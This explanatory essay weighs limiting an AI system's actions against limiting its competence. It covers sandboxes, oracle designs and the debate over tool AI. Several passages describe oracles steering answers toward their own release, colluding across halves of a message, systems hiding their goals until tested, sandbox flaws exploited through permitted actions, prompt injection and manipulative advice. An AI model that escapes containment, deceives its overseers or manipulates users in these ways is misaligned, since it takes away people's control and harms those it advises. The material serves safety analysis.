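# Limiting an AI System's Actions or Limiting Its Competence: Which Makes It Safer?

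## The two views and the terms they use

People who build or run an AI system can make it safer by limiting what it is allowed to do or by limiting its competence. A bank that lets a model answer customers' questions but not access their accounts is limiting its actions. Training a model only on protein structures, as a laboratory might, limits its competence.

Researchers disagree about how much protection comes from limiting an AI system's actions. Sceptics argue that a short list of permitted actions was never a lasting safeguard, because what a system can do depends on its ability, its goals and resources such as passwords, network access and money. Defenders reply that bounded tasks and narrow channels still matter, however capable the model is. Companies now face this question daily. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have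 rejected out of hand the idea of giving its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service. Its developers now routinely work with that level of access.

### One model in four settings

Suppose a language model is skilled enough to find a flaw in a company's payment program. In the most restricted setting, the security team shows it the code, asks whether there is a flaw, and accepts only "yes" or "no". In a less restricted setting, the team lets the same model write a report. The report can explain where the flaw is and how a thief would use it, and a reader could then carry out the theft by following those instructions.

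Once the model can run code in a sandbox with no network connection, it can attack a copy of the payment program, watch the attack fail, and try again. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. If the model then gets a network connection and the company's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept a request as authorised, it can alter the live program and the payments.

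The model is the same in every case. The team widened what the model could output when it went from allowing only the yes-or-no answer to allowing the report. When the team moved the model from the sealed sandbox to the live network, the permitted operation may have stayed the same, because "run this command" covers both cases, but a command that used to return a connection error now moves money.

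Anthropic's own products also differ in where Claude's code runs and what it can reach. The chat service runs the code in a throwaway container on the company's servers. Claude Code works on a developer's own machine, among the developer's files. Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and the user's stored credentials stay outside it.

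### Actions, channels and resources

A system's *action space* is the set of outputs or operations it has permission to produce, such as chess moves, text answers or calls to named software functions. Its *interface* is the channel through which those outputs affect anything outside it, including the people who read them. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no". If an analyst reads the answer and forms an opinion, the immediate effect is small. If the answer instead operates a valve in a chemical plant, the action space is the same, but the interface now gives the model direct control of equipment.

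"Permission" is also ambiguous. A developer can forbid an operation in the model's instructions, or can set up the model's computing environment so that the operation fails. Anthropic treats these as separate layers of defence. Instructions and training shape what Claude tends to do, while sandboxes and network controls strictly limit what it can reach. An action space defined only in the instructions depends on the model following them.

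*Environment-side resources* are things outside the model that widen what its actions can achieve, chiefly credentials, network access, money and computing power. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities that surroundings offer a system, from permissions, the system's authorisations to use them. To post on a social media site, for example, a system needs both access to the site and permission to publish there. Some resources also let a system gain others. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

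Actions and resources can be hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic's engineers used to think of their list of approved internet addresses as a filter on where Claude could send data. They now think of it as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a site gives Claude access to every function the site offers.

### Competence and reach

*Competence* is what a model can work out and carry out, given suitable means. Most of the literature calls this "capability", but that word has several meanings. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", which is what competence means here. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the word for the actions a system can execute with the tools and resources it has, so its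 definition depends on the environment as well as the model. In computer security, a capability is a token that gives its holder the authority to do something.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, keep the word and split it:

- *Absolute capabilities* are the behaviours a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances.
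- *Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus those that would open up through affordances the system could eventually obtain from its present position.

The contextual set sits inside the reachable set, which sits inside the absolute set. A chat model saved in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but until someone loads it, chatting is neither contextual nor reachable. A model in training on a fixed body of text can do nothing except output predictions, so its contextual capabilities stay tiny while its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. For the reachable kind, the authors imagine a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator. (The example is a little awkward. A model that already has a browser could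 arguably do the sum "right now", so the boundary between contextual and reachable depends on how many steps one allows.)

The payment-program model had the same absolute capabilities in all four settings, but the team enlarged its contextual capabilities by hand. It is harder to say what was reachable from inside the sealed sandbox, because that depends on whether the model could break out or persuade someone to carry a file out for it, which can't be determined from a list of its current permissions.

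*Reach* is the set of outcomes a deployed system can bring about, given its competence, its permitted actions and the resources around it. It is similar to Sharkey and colleagues' term reachable capability, which covers behaviours rather than outcomes. Sending an email is a behaviour. If a clerk reads the email and then makes a bank transfer, the transfer is an outcome within the system's reach, even though the system has no access to the bank.

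### Goal-directedness

A system can be very able and still make little use of its ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its skills − random score)

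In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring the blocks as often as it likes with an unreliable instrument. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 15 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16.2 cm but would average 16.6 cm if it fully used its measuring skill. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill allows, which is 1.2 ÷ 1.6, or 0.75. Whatever its skill, a model scores 1 if it does its best and 0 if it picks blocks at random. They infer the skill from separate tests of each subtask, which keeps competence out of the score. Most of the models they tried in early 2025 estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task and much worse when it was one step in a larger one.

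This treats goal-directedness as diligence at an assigned task, but the term often has a different meaning in the safety literature. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning, while a model trained only to match the statistics of human text has no preferences, though a user can give it a goal by describing one in the prompt. Autonomy is a further property, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats as being free from outside control and generating one's own goals and means. By that standard, the chess program has a goal but hardly any autonomy.

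### The three pillars, and an older division

Bengio and colleagues name intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as the three "pillars of agency". *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, which limit how much it can change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars, including *goal-directedness*, to pose the dangers they describe, in which an AI agent escapes human control and resists attempts to shut it down. They infer that eliminating any one pillar would mitigate most categories of that risk.

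If a harm requires all three pillars, removing one prevents it. But the pillars come in degrees, and restrictions usually lower a pillar without removing it. Bengio and colleagues count even a sandboxed system as having some affordances, because it can still influence its human operators. The three-part claim leaves open how low a pillar must be and which one people can most easily keep low. Bengio and colleagues' own proposal, a question-answering system called Scientist AI, reduces two pillars for redundancy.

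In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided the problem differently. He separated capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* describes as "influencing what the AI wants to do". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, says capability control includes both *boxing*, or minimising contact between the AI and the outside world, and *stunting*, or limiting its abilities or its information. Capability control therefore covers both sides of the present question, since boxing limits an AI's actions, channels and resources, while stunting limits its competence. Bostrom saw problems with both methods, because a boxed AI must interact with the world to be useful, and it is hard to stunt an AI enough to make it safe while leaving it useful.

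### The two views, premise by premise

The sceptical view is a composite, and no one author here holds all of it. In its strongest form it runs:

1. What a system can bring about depends on its competence, its goals and the resources around it, as well as on its permitted actions.
2. No useful system lacks an interface. Some person reads its output, or some program consumes it.
3. A sufficiently competent system with aims of its own can turn the access it has into further access.
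4. As systems become more useful, the people in charge gain by widening their permissions and resources, and sooner or later do so.
5. Restrictions on actions therefore protect only while competence stays modest and people hold the line. Lasting safety has to come from limits on competence or from the system's goals.

The point about human operators comes from Bengio and colleagues. Sharkey and colleagues call access that leads to further access "reachable capability". The forecast about incentives comes from Stix and colleagues, who think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade people to grant them permissions or get around the restrictions on their own. None of them draws the conclusion in that form, and Stix and colleagues recommend tight restrictions today.

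The defence of restrictions, also in its strongest form:

1. However competent a system is, it cannot exercise a skill for which it lacks the means.
2. People can inspect and set permissions, credentials and network connections now. They cannot yet say with confidence which skills are dangerous, at what level, or what a system is aiming at.
3. A boundary in the environment works against careless users, attackers and misbehaving models alike.
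4. Much valuable work consists of bounded tasks that need few permissions, so people can have very competent systems without giving them wide reach.
5. Restrictions on tasks and interfaces therefore cut risk today, and go on cutting it as competence grows, for as long as people enforce them.

Stix and colleagues argue for acting on permissions and affordances because experts have not agreed which capabilities would lead to a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or where the thresholds lie. A system's goals are no easier to determine. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems improve, since a system with bad aims may find it useful to behave well. The claim about boundaries comes from Anthropic, which argues that if credentials never enter the sandbox,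 nobody can steal them from it, whatever the cause of the attempt. The premise about bounded tasks is developed most fully in the arguments for tool AI, which leaves the acting to people, and in the engineer Eric Drexler's model of AI services.

The two views are less opposed than they sound, because a limit can be useful even if it doesn't last. They disagree mainly about facts, namely whether a limit that stops today's systems will become less effective as systems grow more competent, and whether people will maintain it once they have to give something up to do so.

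### Which danger?

The answer may also depend on which danger is the concern. Anthropic sorts the risks of its products into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Stix and colleagues divide system failures into misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", where something breaks. Together these give four dangers: accident, misuse, outside attack, and a system pursuing its own aims.

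The risk of accidents is a reason to prefer restricting an AI system's actions to limiting its competence. An accidental fault involves no attempt to get round a restriction. For example, Stix and colleagues recall that early GPT models, when users asked about a certain very rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Limiting competence could even make accidents more common, since Anthropic observes that weaker models misunderstand their circumstances more often and commit more blatant blunders. Stronger models slip up less, but they are also better at reaching a goal by a route that nobody foresaw and no written rule excluded.

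In misuse, a person chooses the goal and carries out the actions. If a model can teach its users to build a biological weapon, an example Sharkey and colleagues use, then taking away its tools achieves little, because its text is enough to enable the harm. Limiting the model's competence, or who may query it, addresses this problem much more directly. Bengio and colleagues concede that Scientist AI has the same weakness. A user could ask it how to make a weapon, or write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next and carries out the answers. Such a program would restore the pillars that Scientist AI's designers removed.

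An outside attacker can misuse a model that has no bad aims. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, and the model acts for the attacker instead of its user. The attacker wants the model's credentials and network connection, so removing them helps regardless of how capable or well-meaning the model is.

A system with aims of its own is harder to restrict, and it is the kind the three pillars describe. It may search the barrier for gaps, and it gets better at this as the model improves. Bengio and colleagues add that such a system, while still weaker than the people around it, would have reason to hide its goals and appear cooperative. A barrier might then hold throughout testing only because the system had not yet tried to get past it.

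## What a system can reach with few permitted actions

How much protection a limit on actions gives depends on what a capable system could still do within it. A simple model makes this question more precise, though it is an aid to thinking and not a published result. In this model, a system's competence is a set of plans, and the system's reach is every outcome that at least one of those plans would bring about with the permitted actions and resources.

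Suppose an AI assistant is allowed to read a company's accounts and email the staff. If it is good enough to spot an error in the accounts, it can get the error corrected by emailing someone who would fix it. It can't empty the company's bank account if it can't make payments itself and nobody on the staff would make them because of an email.

### Fewer actions, and a ceiling

Removing an action never enlarges reach, as long as competence and resources stay the same. Any plan that needs only the shorter list of actions was already available under the longer one. This holds however clever the system is. (It concerns what a system can do, not what it is likely to do. An agent that can delete a database, back it up or ask an engineer for help has more options than one that can only delete it, and is probably less dangerous.)

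A system's reach is also limited by its permitted actions and resources. A more competent system knows more plans, so it can reach more outcomes, but only those that some plan could produce with the same actions and resources. If it already knew every useful plan, further competence would not extend its reach. This limit already accounts for anything the system could obtain through permitted actions, such as a password it can look up.

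Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, develops a closely related mathematical model. Spera lists a system's functions and adds rules of the form "a system that has all of these also gets that one". Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the full set of functions the system can reach, and a plan for a goal exists exactly when the goal is in that set. Starting with fewer functions never leads to more, but a few can still lead to many. In Spera's travel-booking example, the system begins with two functions, understanding a request and looking up the traveller's profile, and ends with all twelve, including booking flights and arranging insurance. The calculation doesn't account for how clever the system is, so it gives only an upper limit on what a particular system can reach.

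Researchers have also measured how far real agents fall short of the influence their environments allow. They use a quantity called empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. This is roughly how much of the future the agent could determine by its choices. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) compared the influence that language-model agents had in small puzzles with the maximum the puzzles allowed. The agents fell further below the maximum as the researchers added boxes to a grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi. The agents used 2024 models such as GPT-4o-mini, and today's models would presumably come closer.

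The agent's influence also depended on its surroundings. On one grid, fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares. When the researchers made the boxes movable, the agent had far more influence with the same kinds of move. In another test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site before it could administer the shop. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs, and its estimated influence rose when it typed a valid login.

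Both sides can accept that removing actions can't extend a system's reach, and that this reach has a limit. They disagree about how high the limit is for any interface useful enough to be worth using.

### Why counting actions misleads

A short list of actions can still allow an enormous number of plans. A system that chooses among three actions at each of 20 steps has 3^20 possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. This makes testing hard. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers a tester who can only observe what an agent would do in each situation. If the agent's memory holds 20 entries with three possible values each, the paper's result means that the tester needs at least 3^20 + 19 observations to be sure, for every possible agent, that it never makes a dangerous request.

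But the number of possible sequences is a poor guide to how much a system can affect. A ten-digit calculator with four operations accepts about 4 × 10^20 different calculations, but each one only puts a number on a small display, and the user's keystrokes determine that number. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a paper on what makes something an agent, counts only the difference that a choice between actions makes. By that standard, the calculator has no influence. A system that can only open a dam's floodgates or leave them shut has just two options, but it can flood a valley by opening them.

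Variety of behaviour is just as misleading a measure of capability. In customer-service tests by Song and colleagues, the more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls, while weaker ones made up invalid calls and received many different error messages. Ranking the models by how many different states they visited nearly reversed their order by capability.

### Measuring an interface in bits

Bits are a better measure of how much a system can choose through an interface. A choice among N options is worth log2 N bits, so a choice between two options is worth one bit. The figure for prose below assumes a 3,000-character page and about one bit per character, a common estimate that accounts for how predictable English is.

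| Output | Possible choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One choice from a ten-item menu | 10 | 3.3 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | about 1 million | 20 |
| Three actions over 20 steps | about 3.5 billion | 31.7 |
| A page of prose | about 10^900 | about 3,000 |

These are upper limits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes in its discussion of empowerment that an actual policy may achieve less than the capacity available to it.

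In a given situation, a system with k bits of output can choose among at most 2^k outcomes, which limits how precisely it can steer. To pay a certain sum to a certain account on a certain day, for example, a system has to specify all those details, and a single "yes" is enough only if someone else has prepared the payment. But a system with few bits of output can still make high-stakes decisions, as the system at the dam does with one bit per decision.

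An interface can also carry more bits than its designers intended. Suppose an AI system may answer only "yes" or "no", but can choose the second within a minute at which its answer appears. It has 120 options, or 6.9 bits, if anyone or anything outside responds to the timing. The engineers would have to release every answer on a fixed schedule to keep the output at one bit.

### Two kinds of oracle

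*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) uses *oracle* to mean an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. This is a severe restriction, but an oracle that gives free-form answers can still achieve a great deal. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) therefore proposes two stricter designs. It assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its greatest reward from escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle free to choose any answer would give that one.

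The *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose answers from a list its users wrote in advance. If no answer on the list could lead to its release, intelligence won't help it escape. But the users have to judge correctly which answers are safe, perhaps by estimating the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. The oracle must also optimize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but together form a dangerous message.

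Using several oracles brings back the same danger. Suppose the users are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check the first half on its own, each oracle could supply half of a harmful ten-bit message, and both would benefit from the release that follows. The arrangement is safe only if the users can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second.

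The drawback is that users can't ask whatever they like. Some questions are unsuitable because the answer can affect the outcome. If an oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it and make the prediction true. For other questions, there is no obvious way to score the answer. In *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, Armstrong gave the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The users would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, compare them after a year, and reward the oracle if its choice had done better. This method is ingenious but slow for getting a single name, and a free choice from a million names already carries about 20 bits of information.

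The *counterfactual oracle* can give long answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to make it safe by changing what earns it a reward:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle answers, and a chance event decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people do see it, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero.
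4. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols, the reward is I × S(F, o). I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that favors honest estimates, such as minus the squared error. An answer affects the reward only if it is hidden, so the oracle does best to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes. The actual world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

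Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if its published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because it predicted what the profit would be if nobody saw the forecast. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5 for this company, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to exactly 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

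The counterfactual oracle's answers are slightly off whenever reading them changes the result. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once somebody acts on them. For most other purposes it is a drawback, and the design has other limitations. The question has to be precise enough for an automatic process to score the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is erased, because the first might then predict a world that the second has influenced.

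A low-bandwidth oracle's short outputs limit what it can achieve. A counterfactual oracle may write at length, so it could achieve as much as any other text system. Its safety comes from a limit on its goals, which gives it no reason to use that freedom. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that such oracles are safer only to the degree that they become blind to the consequences of their own predictions, and that nobody yet knows how to structure training to make this more likely.

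Commenters on *Contest* found a problem that remains even if the oracle has no bad motives. One proposal was to have an oracle predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum if nobody saw its answer. But a hostile AI might arise in that scenario and write some of the posts. By predicting those posts accurately, the oracle would pass on the hostile AI's manipulations.

### Four systems under the model

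A superhuman chess program is the usual example of great ability with little danger. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each move can carry about five bits and 40 moves about 200, enough to spell out a message of some forty letters if the program stopped trying to win. Nobody reads chess moves as letters, so the program affects only the game and any bets on the result. But existing chess programs are weak evidence that restricting actions makes a system safe, because their competence is as narrow as their action space. A better test is to imagine a generally intelligent system that can output only chess moves. If its opponent is another program and nobody studies the games for hidden meanings, the most it can do is still to win the game.

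The translator is less reassuring because its task is narrow but its output is free text. Suppose a page has 20 sentences and each has four acceptable translations. A faithful translator's choices can then carry 40 bits of information, compared with about 3,000 for a page of free text. The lower figure applies only if someone checks the translation. A user who can't read the original might not notice a missing "not" in a contract or a wrong dose in a prescription, so in practice the system can output any text that looks plausible. Checking its output against a second, independent translation would lower the limit again, but the work would have to be done twice.

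A text adviser's ceiling depends heavily on its reader, because it includes whatever the reader can do and would do on the system's advice. The same adviser can reach more by writing to a company's treasurer than to a trainee, and more still if the treasurer is easy to persuade. Franco and Gershenson compare a chatbot that leads someone into a crime to a program that passes instructions to another machine for execution. They conclude that there is no general way to check whether a text will be unsafe once a person reads it. Song and colleagues list indirect influence on other people's beliefs and decisions among the things that empowerment leaves out. A central question in the debate about tool AI is whether advice gives a system that much power over people.

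An agent that can run code may have only one permitted action, "run this program", but the program can be anything. Franco and Gershenson show why a list of approved tools gives little protection once it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent doesn't have to request a forbidden program by name, because it can give the same program to the interpreter as data. They also prove that no filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while allowing all others. Real agents have limited time and memory, so checking them is possible in principle but takes impractically long in the worst case.

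This result limits prediction much more than it limits containment. A filter can still stop every dangerous program if its owners accept that it will also stop many harmless ones. A sealed sandbox doesn't need to distinguish dangerous programs from harmless ones, because it lets any program run and limits what the program can access. Inside the sandbox, the most the agent can do is nearly everything that can be computed with the available time and memory. Outside, the limit depends on what the sandbox is connected to, as it did for the model that examined the payment program.

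### Harmless tools that leak a key together

Removing an action can't extend what a system can do, but adding one may extend it by more than the new action could achieve alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes a user who installs a research assistant that can only read files and a separate helper that can only use the network. The agent that runs both can read a file and send it over the network. Spera proves the general point with three functions and one rule. Two agents each hold a harmless function, and the two functions together produce a forbidden third, which checking each part separately can't detect.

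*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak observed at Brown University. A developer asked an agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku to copy a configuration file from one project into another, and later to publish the new project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The file contained a private key for an online service. Copying the file is harmless, and so is publishing an ordinary project, but together the two actions put the key on the internet. The leak required neither an attacker nor bad aims.

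The researchers then replayed the session under different kinds of protection. A sandbox with one fixed policy didn't stop the key from leaking, because it allowed publishing and had no way to identify the file as sensitive. Blocking the network would have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped the developer from publishing anything, and Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off such a restriction quickly. Their own system sets a new policy for each use of a tool, so it could hide the configuration file from the publishing tool while allowing access to the rest of the project. This worked in all three scenarios they tried, but they supplied the correct policies themselves, which is arguably the hardest part.

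*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the restriction to the information instead. Each piece of data carries a list of the places it may go, and anything an agent makes from several pieces may go only where all of them could. A summary of a confidential document therefore can't be sent anywhere the document couldn't. The method covers only data whose movements it can track, so it would miss a secret that the agent conveyed less directly.

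### When the boundary is software

The model's weakest assumption is that the boundary holds perfectly, so that the system can take only the permitted actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same assumption when they suppose that an oracle can affect the world only through its answers. But most real boundaries are programs, and programs have bugs. If a sandbox has a flaw, "run a program that exploits the flaw" is a plan that uses only a permitted action. The ceiling was therefore always higher than the designers thought, because it included outcomes beyond the sandbox.

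A weak system never finds such a plan, so tests on weak systems make the boundary look sound. A stronger system may find it, and it then looks to the people in charge as if competence had raised the ceiling. This is probably the best reading of the sceptics' claim that restrictions wear out. They can accept that every system has a ceiling and still doubt that anyone knows how high it is.

A system doesn't always need to be clever to go beyond its permitted actions. In one test by Song and colleagues, agents were supposed to use a copy of the discussion site Reddit on a test server. In 40% of its runs, a Qwen model went to outside websites instead, including the real Reddit. Nothing blocked those sites, so the model could act on the open web.

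The actions a system is allowed to take partly determine how exposed its boundary is. An agent that runs code can probe its sandbox thousands of times, using the error messages to adjust its next attempt. A system that can give only one yes-or-no answer, released at a fixed time, has almost no means of attack, because a program that exploits a flaw usually takes far more than one bit to write.

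## Tool AI: leaving the acting to people

Advocates of tool AI would let a system become very competent, as long as it only supplies information or plans and people decide what to do with them. They accept that such a system can still affect the world through whatever its readers are able and willing to do on its advice, and they rely on those readers as the safeguard.

Holden Karnofsky gave the idea its best-known form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he declined to recommend the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that fit what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from an all-powerful agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that its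 goals were safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought a tool would be much safer and would let people experiment before they trusted it to act.

### A program that ends with a report

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The scoring doesn't depend on whether the driver follows the route, so it creates no incentive to trick anyone.

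A year earlier, he had sketched a generally intelligent version in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In simplified form, the program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) looks like this:

```
goal = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = evaluate(outcome, goal)
    if score is the highest so far: best = action
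report(best)
```

An agent would run the same program as the tool, except that its last line would be `execute(best)`. The tool's last line opens something like a route map, which breaks the plan into parts and shows the predicted consequences at different times and under different assumptions. The programmers fix the data and the list of actions in advance. If more data could improve the answer, the tool reports that too, and a person decides whether to collect it. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

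Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from the oracles of earlier discussions, which he understood as agents trapped in a box, with goals they would act on if they got out. His proposal therefore restricts what the system can do and also claims that it has no goals. Much of the later argument is about whether a system with restricted actions can still have goals.

### What the argument needs

Set out as premises, the case for safety is roughly this:

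1. The system does nothing except report.
2. A person understands the plan and its likely consequences before anyone acts on it.
3. That person is free to refuse, and nothing in the system works to influence the decision.

If all three hold, a harmful plan goes ahead only when somebody knowingly chooses it. *Tools versus agents*, an early response to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: killing everyone, or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher. A tool would display both, and the user could easily reject the first.

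The argument doesn't cover misuse, and Karnofsky never claimed it did. He told Tallinn that such a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, including control of the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

Tallinn objected mainly to the first premise. As with Scientist AI, anyone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that acts on its answers. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool would still only be answering questions. Karnofsky granted that this would probably work, but replied that hooking up a master was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", a prediction about people that has turned out poorly.

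### Yudkowsky's reply: searching, checking and explaining

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "show people plans" is an English phrase, not a design, and that the dangers appear when someone tries to write the program. He didn't argue that tools were a bad idea.

Yudkowsky began with the search for plans. Karnofsky's program loops over every possible action, which no real program could do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A Rubik's Cube offers 18 possible turns at each step, so there are about 10^25 sequences of 20 turns. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. To outdo them, a tool would also have to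 do original research and write its own code.

The tool would therefore need most of what an agent needs, including an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world and a way of finding good plans without trying them all. Yudkowsky expected a tool and an agent to look much more alike inside than outside. This is a strong argument that a tool could not get by with less competence. It is a weaker argument that the tool would have aims in the world, since a program can search hard for a high-scoring plan without aiming to get it carried out.

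He also argued that people may be unable to check what the search finds. A user who asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn should move could get a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, the user can't tell by looking whether the protein will fold as predicted.

This threatens the second premise more for some tasks than for others. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells without understanding how the tool found it, and a computer can check a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read. A ten-year economic plan is much harder to check, because there is only one economy to try it on and the worst effects may come last.

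Users who don't want to take answers on faith could demand plans they can understand. But then the tool's score depends partly on what happens in the user's mind, so the search favors reports that produce the right reaction. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur.

Suppose a patient asks a tool AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. One treatment costs $20,000 and works nine times out of ten. The tool's score rewards low cost and accurate predictions, and the tool can predict how the patient will react to each possible answer. It could answer that the patient will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient then despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the score counts these effects of the tool's own report, this answer scores better than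 the real treatment on both cost and accuracy, and the tool could choose it without any malice.

Yudkowsky argued that each attempt to make the instruction precise creates a new way for it to go wrong. If the score instead rewards good outcomes and ignores accuracy, the tool may give false information that leads the patient to do what the tool rates as best. If it rewards the patient's happiness, the tool may recommend drugs. He didn't think any one of these failures was certain.

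### Can explaining be a fixed procedure?

Karnofsky's solution was to keep the explanation separate from the search. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, he applied this to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The printing and answering would follow fixed procedures that didn't maximize anything. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

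Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has no human-readable plan to print. It predicts its own future sensory inputs by combining a vast range of programs, which may represent the world in any way, and its plans are only output signals. He also doubted that any fixed procedure could explain a plan well. Every plan has countless effects, so a useful report has to pick out those the user cares about, which requires a model of the user. For example, if one of two ways to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, the report should mention that if the user would care about it.

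Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think like a person, yet its route map shows people what they need to know. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out.

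Language models now routinely understand questions about a plan, which Yudkowsky called a very hard problem, and answer them in clear English. But their explanations come from a model that has learned what people find convincing, not from a fixed procedure like the one Karnofsky had in mind. Even a clear explanation can leave out something important, such as the music collection.

### What a person's approval adds

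Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought a good deal about what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestions, but hadn't managed to state it precisely. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 candidate plans, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer would spot nine of the ten. If the tool's choice doesn't depend on how a plan looks to the reviewer, a harmful plan gets through once in 1,000 times, compared with once in 100 without the reviewer, so approval cuts the risk by 90%.

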